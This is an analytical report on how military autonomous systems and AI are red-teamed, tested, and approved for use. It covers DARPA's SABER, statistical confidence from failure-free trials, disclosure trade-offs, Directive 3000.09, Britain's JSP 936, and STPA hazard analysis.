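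The clearest successor to the proposal is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, set it up to build a red team for military AI that could serve as an example for others. Researchers had already poisoned training data, fooled image recognition with printed patterns, and stolen models by querying them in laboratories. The concern behind SABER was that the armed forces had no established way to find out whether such attacks would work on equipment in the field.

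The programme concentrates on ground vehicles and aircraft that use AI. Broadly, its red team surveys known attacks, chooses the promising ones, turns them into usable tools, and tries them on complete systems in realistic exercises. It repeats the process as the attacks and systems change. The team can combine attacks on the AI with hacking, electronic warfare and physical objects, which matters because battlefield systems have several layers of protection. A printed pattern that fools a camera may achieve nothing against a vehicle that also has radar, unless someone jams the radar too.

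SABER could therefore help show how far laboratory success rates exaggerate the danger, though DARPA may never publish its figures. By late 2026, DARPA had made SABER's aims public but did not appear to have published its findings on any particular system. Outsiders cannot tell from the aims alone whether the red team works better than the ones the Board had been recommending since 2012.

### Why a red team cannot clear a system

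As in laboratory experiments, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may mean only that the red team lacked the right idea, the right equipment or enough time. According to the 2016 study, an autonomous system's points of attack "will not all be discovered prior to deployment".

One reason is the number of possible combinations. Suppose a vehicle has 12 sensors and communication links that an enemy could interfere with. A red team can test them one at a time in 12 trials, but there are also 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. At one trial a day, testing all of these would take 298 days, more than a year of working days. The team would also have tried only one kind of interference on each, and an update during that year could make the early results obsolete.

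Using two red teams gives some idea of how much they have missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. If one team finds a weaknesses, the other finds b, and m of these are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

N ≈ ab / m

If one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different weaknesses between them, so about four remain undiscovered.

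The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold. If both teams find the same ten weaknesses, the formula gives a total of ten, which implies that none remain. But two teams of software specialists with the same training could easily find the same ten and both overlook a way to make operators distrust the machine. The method is therefore most misleading when the teams share a blind spot.

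A red team funded by the manager of the programme it is attacking has a reason not to find anything that would cause a long delay. The Board wanted the senior official for counter autonomy to be independent for much the same reason, but it asked the services, which also buy the systems, to create the red teams.

Red teams are still useful because engineers can fix the weaknesses they find before an enemy exploits them. Engineers can also repeat each successful attack after every update to check that the weakness has not returned. But a red team cannot quantify the remaining risk, and a commander who takes its failure to find a weakness as proof of safety has misunderstood the exercise. The Board published a separate report on testing in 2024.

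### "Hard and poorly understood"

Pilling (2015) was blunter about how little engineers could guarantee. In *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a research review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, he described autonomous systems as "hard and poorly understood" and wrote that "we have no reliable production processes" for them.

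Pilling was describing only some of the machines that run without an operator. He placed all such machines on a scale of how much uncertainty they have to handle. Automatic systems, such as traffic lights that follow a timer and respond to a pedestrian's button, are at the simple end. They have few possible inputs and a fixed response to each, so an engineer can check them all. Autonomous systems are at the other end and have to adapt to surroundings that nobody can fully list in advance, so a method that works well for traffic lights may be useless for a patrol vehicle.

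The phrase "poorly understood" mainly concerns how to build these systems dependably, whereas the American studies of 2016 and 2020 paid more attention to how an enemy might attack them. The two problems are connected, because engineers who cannot predict how a machine will behave in an unfamiliar place also cannot predict what it will do when an enemy deliberately makes a familiar place look strange. Pilling also agreed with the Board that trust was essential, because operators will abandon a system they do not trust. He thought human interaction and the laws of war might hold back autonomy more than technical problems.

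His most practical proposal was a recorder like an aircraft's black box. It would store each decision a machine made and what led to it, with all the equipment set to a common clock so that investigators could work out what caused what. The Board asked for a similar record in 2016. Such records could have shown exactly what the dock operator's message did to the uncrewed boat in Channel Islands Harbor.

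The proposal has limits. A log may show that the software classified a bush as a soldier without showing why. If a small drone crashes behind enemy lines, its operators lose the recorder, and an enemy who recovers it gets a detailed account of how the drone makes decisions.

Pilling's review surveys other people's research and is more than ten years old. Engineers have since learned much more about building such machines, as Waymo's millions of driverless miles show. But Waymo's trouble correcting its cars' behaviour around school buses suggests that Pilling's warning about production methods still partly applies.

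### Who gets to read about a weakness

Pilling's report and the Board's 2012 and 2016 studies are public, but the full version of *Counter Autonomy* is not. The public has only a summary with four pages of main text, where the entry for the recommendation on intelligence reads "Sensitive content – N/A". In its list of reports, the Board marks some restricted ones as available on a secret network or to holders of a government card. It marks the full version of *Counter Autonomy* only "Contact DSB", without giving a reason.

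The Board published five studies in 2020 and restricted the full version of all five, so the restriction does not mean the report must contain something unusually alarming.

One argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of how to defeat a drone would help attackers, and the armed forces may need years to repair thousands of drones. Secrecy also protects attacks that the United States may want to use itself. If American researchers find a flaw in software that an enemy also uses, publishing it would let the enemy fix it.

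However, designers cannot avoid a mistake they have never heard of. Some makers of small military drones are new to defence and may have few employees with security clearances. Makers of robotaxis and delivery drones use similar sensors and software but may have no access to military findings. A weakness that a military red team finds in one machine may therefore reappear in others.

A simple comparison helps to show when each side is right. Let H be the harm if an enemy uses the weakness before it is repaired, and q the probability that the enemy would discover it in that time without help. Suppose that n other designs are under way, that each has a probability r of repeating the mistake if its designers do not know about it, and that each repetition costs C. If publication tells the enemy everything and prevents every repetition, it is worthwhile when

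nrC > (1 − q)H

With four other designs, a 30 per cent chance of repetition in each, and H twice as large as C, publication is justified if q is above 40 per cent. Nobody can measure q precisely, but the formula is useful for deciding what to ask. Secrecy makes most sense when a weakness is unrepaired, is confined to one system, and is unlikely to be found by an enemy. The case for secrecy is weaker if the weakness has been repaired, is common, or is easy to discover.

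Enemies can find weaknesses in small drones more easily than they once could in expensive weapons, because armies lose drones constantly and an enemy can take the wreckage apart or buy the same components. Cryptographers have long assumed that enemies will capture and study their systems. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. His principle is a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but autonomous systems cannot follow it fully. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but it may have to retrain and retest a drone's software to remove a weakness in how it recognises objects.

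Software companies commonly compromise by telling the manufacturer about a flaw privately and publishing it after a fixed period, often about 90 days. A military version would need longer periods and a decision about which manufacturers to tell. It could also share the general lesson but withhold the instructions for exploiting the flaw. The Board did this in 2016, when it warned publicly that an enemy could exploit a drone's return-to-base mode but did not explain how to trigger that mode on any particular aircraft. After the towing accident in California, the Navy could likewise have told every boatbuilder that one mistaken message had released a safety lock, but withheld the message's format until it had fixed the boats.

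## Testing for rare and unknown failures

A red team tries to show that a system can fail, but testers also have to estimate how often it will fail, because commanders need that figure to decide whether soldiers should use it. The main American rule on testing autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets on their own, and "semi-autonomous" weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

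### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request operator input.

Scharre (2023) noted that the current edition of the directive replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", and called the new wording softer. It is also more accurate, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But the directive doesn't quantify sufficient confidence. It leaves a senior official to set the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

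The directive's definition of failure is unusually broad, covering human error and software faults as well as jamming, spoofing, decoys and supply-chain tampering. Carmakers have separate standards for accidents and attacks, but anyone testing a weapon under the directive has to consider both.

The failure that matters most is an "unintended engagement", which means using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It includes unacceptable collateral damage. The 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado would count because, although the crew fired deliberately, nobody intended to attack a British aircraft. The directive requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, because a weapon that never fired would have none.

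The directive's rules on retesting are more precise. They require tailored tests for each new or revised "operating state", such as standby, search, attack or return. A change to the state transition matrix, a table showing which state can lead to which, may mean testing the entire system again. For example, an update might let a drone go straight from return to attack, adding a new path between existing states. The rule is sensible because a machine that is safe in every state can still change state at the wrong moment, as the uncrewed boat did in the Californian harbour.

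The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however, so it did not cover that boat. Nor does it cover a micro-drone that only scouts, even if soldiers use its pictures to decide where to shoot. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, which probably include many of the attack drones now flying in Ukraine.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. A Patriot battery firing automatically at missiles would probably qualify, though Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons must still be tested. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals. The weapon must still be tested, but the senior officials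 do not check the results.

### An overdue update and a smaller test office

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In July, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 90-day deadline had passed by the end of September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text was probably still in force.

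In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If people monitor actions that AI initiates instead of starting each one themselves, they will probably catch fewer of its mistakes, and testers will have to find more of them beforehand.

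The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has fewer people for this work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He described some of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Testing continued after the cuts because the Army, Navy and other services run most tests themselves. The office checks their work and, under the directive, sets standards for realistic tests, approves the plans for major programmes, and decides what data the services must collect after a weapon enters use. With half the staff, the office cannot examine as many plans as closely, unless it really was duplicating work.

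The effect of the cuts on safety is hard to measure. A flaw that the office overlooks may stay hidden until an accident, and even then nobody can easily tell whether a larger office would have found it. The cuts are good evidence that the Pentagon has less capacity for independent checking, but not that any particular weapon has become more dangerous.

### Britain's rule on dependable AI

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It covers AI across the armed forces and the ministry, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. Teams must manage an AI system's risks from the first plan until disposal, and defence organisations must appoint senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI.

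The British rule, JSP 936, would cover a scouting drone that recognises people with AI, but the American rule would not. A missile that selects targets by fixed criteria, without AI, would fall under the American rule and perhaps not JSP 936. The Californian boat might have fallen outside both, because it was unarmed and the lock that failed to keep it passive was probably ordinary software. JSP 936 would have applied only if the boat's autonomy package counted as AI.

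Neither document sets a general limit on how often a machine may fail. British defence engineers instead write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A US Department of Defense (2026) guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends something similar, called an assurance case, along with adversarial testing and "runtime assurance", in which separate software monitors the machine during use and steps in if it leaves safe limits.

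A safety case makes engineers write down their assumptions, where others can challenge them, but it can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe anyway.

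### What a clean record can prove

Testers can calculate how much confidence a clean record deserves. If a drone has a probability p of failing on any one flight, and the flights are independent, the probability that n flights all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

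p ≈ 3/n

After 300 flights without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the flights cannot show that. The table applies this calculation to the roughly 300,000 drones that the Pentagon has asked manufacturers about, if each flew once.

| Test flights without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 300,000 flights |
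|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 3 |

By this method, the Pentagon would have to fly as many tests as it has drones, without a failure, to show that no more than about three of the drones would fail. A single failure in 300 flights raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse than American drivers. Those drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's fleet, at the two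 million miles a week it was driving in 2025, could cover 275 million miles in under three years, but the company would change the software many times during that period.

Testers can learn more from each flight if they already suspect which conditions cause failures. Suppose a drone's camera performs poorly only in low sun, which occurs on 2 per cent of flights. If 300 flights in low sun all succeed, the failure rate in those conditions is below about 1 per cent, so low sun causes failures on no more than about 0.02 per cent of all flights. Ordinary testing would need 15,000 flights without a failure to show the same thing. However, testers can only target conditions that someone has thought of.

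### Estimating the share of failures still unseen

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much is missing from a list of known failures in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. Investigators sort all the incidents so far into kinds and count the kinds that have occurred exactly once. If there are N incidents and f₁ kinds seen once, then

P(the next incident is of a new kind) ≈ f₁/N

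For example, a delivery company may have records of 200 incidents. Snagged lines and flat batteries account for dozens each, but 12 kinds have happened only once, such as a dog running off with the line. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

If an investigator takes one of the 200 reports out of the file at random, the other 199 will include no incident of the same kind only if that kind occurred once, which is true of 12 of the 200 reports. If the order of the incidents doesn't matter, the next report should have roughly the same 12 in 200 chance of describing a kind not already in the file.

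A company can use the estimate to judge whether its investigators are still learning about new problems or mostly seeing old ones again. But the estimate depends on how they sort the reports. If they combined the 12 unusual kinds into pairs, for instance by treating sun glare and headlight glare as one kind, no kind would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would fall to zero without any change in the drones.

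Missing reports also distort the estimate. If six of the 12 unusual incidents had never reached the investigators, the estimate would be 6/194, or about 3 per cent. That could easily happen where investigators investigate only serious accidents, as the Army's central investigators do.

A low figure is also not always reassuring, because the method does not estimate how severe a new kind of incident will be. Even if all 200 incidents on a list involve broken parts or late parcels, the next new kind could kill someone.

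### When opponents and users change

Both methods assume that future flights will resemble past ones. The assumption can fail even without an opponent. If testers make 300 flights on ten days at one desert range, and the failures depend on the weather, they have something closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten clean trials give an upper bound of about 26 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30 per cent, because it is less accurate for so few trials.)

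An opponent can make the results far more misleading. A flaw that appears naturally on one flight in 10,000 has a 97 per cent chance of staying hidden during 300 tests. If an opponent discovers the cause and can reproduce it on a share a of flights, the failure rate becomes

a + (1 − a)p

If a is 5 per cent, the failure rate rises 500-fold, from 0.01 per cent to about 5 per cent. The test result may have been correct when the testers recorded it, but they obtained it under conditions in which nobody was trying to trigger the flaw.

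Good and Turing's estimate fails for a similar reason. An opponent who knows which attacks the defenders have seen will look for one they haven't seen, so the chance that the next attack is new could be well above 6 per cent.

A system's own operators also change over time. If software makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions and alert operators catch 90 per cent of the mistakes during tests, one in 10,000 decisions goes wrong. If the operators catch only half after six quiet months, the failure rate would be one in 2,000, five times higher, with the same software. A short test with fresh operators cannot measure this increase, so there is good reason to repeat tests with crews who have used the system for months.

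Conditions like these are the strongest argument for the continuous testing that the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommended. The Pentagon has traditionally tied tests to purchasing milestones, such as the start of production. The Board thought this too rigid for AI, whose performance can change when the sensors, the data or the enemy changes. It wanted testing and assessments of opponents to continue after a system enters use.

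The right speed for testing depends on how quickly the threat changes. For software that recognises tanks, the Board considered current methods generally adequate, because armies replace their tanks slowly. Equipment for blocking roadside bombs may need an update within days or hours when the bombers change tactics, so computers would have to run most of the tests and people would review the results. Electronic warfare software may have to adapt while it is operating, too quickly for anyone to test each change. For this software, the Board recommended "guardrails" that limit what it accepts and does, and a warning to operators when the software receives data unlike anything in its training.

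Small drones in Ukraine are probably most like the roadside bombs, which makes continuous testing attractive but expensive. An army that updated its drones every two weeks and flew 300 tests after each update would need 7,800 flights a year to keep the upper bound on each version's failure rate at 1 per cent. Simulations are cheaper, but they can only test drones against enemy tricks that somebody has programmed.

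Automated tests can also be attacked. One method the Board listed is taking control of testing data to influence the outcome. For example, someone who removed the difficult pictures from a test set could make unsafe software pass without changing it. This might go unnoticed for longer if fewer people look at the results.

The Board gave its advice nine months before the cuts to the test office. The Board's task included finding duplicated work, so it was not defending every existing procedure. But in continuous testing, someone must collect and examine data for as long as a weapon is in use, and the cuts left fewer independent staff to do this.

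### Analysing a boat under tow

Engineers can find some hazards without waiting for a failure in testing. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to study accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. She and John Thomas set out the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts treat safety as a control problem and ask who or what can give each command, what information the command is based on, and when it would be dangerous.

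The uncrewed boat that capsized its towboat in California is a convenient example because published accounts describe most of the system. The analysis starts from a loss to be avoided, such as the death of someone on the towboat. The hazard is a condition that could lead to that loss, in this case the uncrewed boat moving under its own engine power while the towline is attached.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. An operator on the dock sends messages to the boat. The boat's autonomy software can request engine power, and its onboard controls either pass the request to the engine or block it. Information should also travel back to the operator, showing the boat's mode and whether it is still under tow. The analysts can see from the diagram that the towboat captain, who is closest to the danger, has no control over the engine, even before they have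 thought of a reason it might start.

The analysts then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The command here is to enable autonomous mode.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | The operator means to enable another boat but selects the one under tow |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The crew casts off near rocks, and the boat drifts towards them |
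| Someone gives it too early or too late | The operator enables the mode just before the crew casts off |
| It stays in force for too long | The mode is still on when the crew attaches a line for the trip home |

The last row is a useful discovery because a team that thought only about the trip out to sea might forget to protect the boat on the way back.

For each unsafe command, the analysts look for causes. For example, the operator's screen may show two boats with similar names, or it may show the mode the operator requested instead of the one the boat is in.

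The causes suggest safeguards. The onboard controls could block engine power whenever a sensor detects tension on the tow hook. This would protect the towing crew whichever message the operator sent, but the sensor could miss a tow when the line was slack, and a sensor stuck in the "under tow" position would leave the boat without power at sea. A stop control on the towboat would let the captain intervene, but it would need protection against interference, because an opponent who imitated its signal could stop the boat during a mission. The analysts therefore have to add each safeguard to the diagram and examine its commands too.

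STPA does not produce a probability, so it cannot replace test flights or show that a hazard is rare enough to accept. It also depends on the diagram, so if the analysts leave out the dock operator, they will not find the mistake the operator made. The example above also benefits from hindsight.

Some evidence suggests that the method finds problems in practice. Leveson reports that when analysts applied it to the American missile defence system, they found so many ways it could launch an interceptor by accident that the government spent six months fixing them before going ahead. She has an interest in the method's success, and outsiders cannot check the details. But an accidental launch is too rare and dangerous for anyone to estimate its probability by repeated trials, so some analysis of this kind was necessary.

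### Test first, or learn in war

Tests and analysis take time, and people may die before a useful weapon is approved. In 2024, a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, which had no system that could shoot it down. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

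ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone equipment that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the equipment. Officials should give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and one service should accept another's test results. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a revised version in November.

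The principle is right, but applying it requires estimating both risks. Consider a base that expects to lose one person every five months to drones, and an interceptor that would halve the losses. Six more months of testing would lead to 0.6 additional deaths on average. Suppose the base would fire the interceptor 100 times in those months, and that each failure would kill one person on its own side. If the interceptor has passed 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent, or one expected death in 100 firings. The commander can't tell from those trials whether waiting is worse than going ahead. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound would be 0.3 expected deaths, fewer than the 0.6 from waiting, so the commander should go ahead.

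Accepting another service's results saves time and loses little, provided that the equipment and its use are the same. The memo forbids a service from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. But people can easily misjudge which changes are material. For example, if the drone's carbon-fibre frame helped set off the cartridge at Fort Polk, a review of the same cartridge on another drone might have missed the danger.

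War can also reveal problems that tests at home miss. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2024 that small American drones had done poorly in Ukraine. The head of Skydio, a leading American manufacturer, acknowledged the drones' bad reputation. The company used what it learned there about Russian jamming to develop a newer model. It would have struggled to learn this in the United States, where rules that protect aircraft and telephone networks restrict jamming, even for tests.

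However, militaries do not automatically learn from failures in wartime. The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo entered the Second World War after very little live testing, partly because each one was expensive. It ran too deep, its magnetic detonator was unreliable, and its contact detonator often failed on a direct hit. Submarine crews began reporting problems soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, tended to blame the crews. The faults also hid one another, since a torpedo that passed under a ship did not test its contact detonator. The Navy did not fix the last major fault until the autumn of 1943. A few dozen live shots before the war would probably have exposed all three faults, because they caused frequent failures.

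Fielding in stages can limit the damage from rarer failures. Suppose testers miss a flaw that causes a drone to have an accident on one flight in 1,000. If an army issues 300,000 drones at once and each flies once, it can expect 300 accidents. If it issues 3,000 first, it can expect three accidents, and there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one that reveals the flaw. But the army benefits only if somebody reports the accident, investigators identify the cause, and an official is willing to hold back the other 297,000 drones. Crews reported the failures of the Mark 14 torpedo, but the Navy took nearly two years to finish identifying the causes and acting on them.

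Limited use also gives the enemy wreckage to study. This is a reason to field equipment early if engineers can update it quickly, and to be cautious about fielding anything whose main value is surprise.

The amount of testing required before use should also depend on what failure would do. Early use makes sense for a passive sensor that might miss a drone, because soldiers can keep their existing methods as a backup. A weapon that might hit an airliner needs far more testing first, since one failure could kill hundreds of people. In both cases, engineers should finish the quick work before anyone uses the equipment, including a hazard analysis and trials in conditions they already expect to be difficult. An STPA hazard analysis of a small boat might take only weeks, so urgency is seldom a good reason to skip it.

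The Pentagon is reorganising to test and field equipment faster. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare a single command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its leaders want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project is to develop a procurement process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and one task force appears set to handle operational testing, training and deployment together. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

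Combining these jobs has an advantage, because soldiers who train with a drone notice problems that testers missed. The Defense Science Board wanted to close the gap between testing and training for this reason. But a task force under pressure to deploy drones would also be judging whether they are ready. Its verdicts would be easier to trust if people outside it could see the accident reports and order a retest. The Pentagon's independent test office now has about half as many people to do that.
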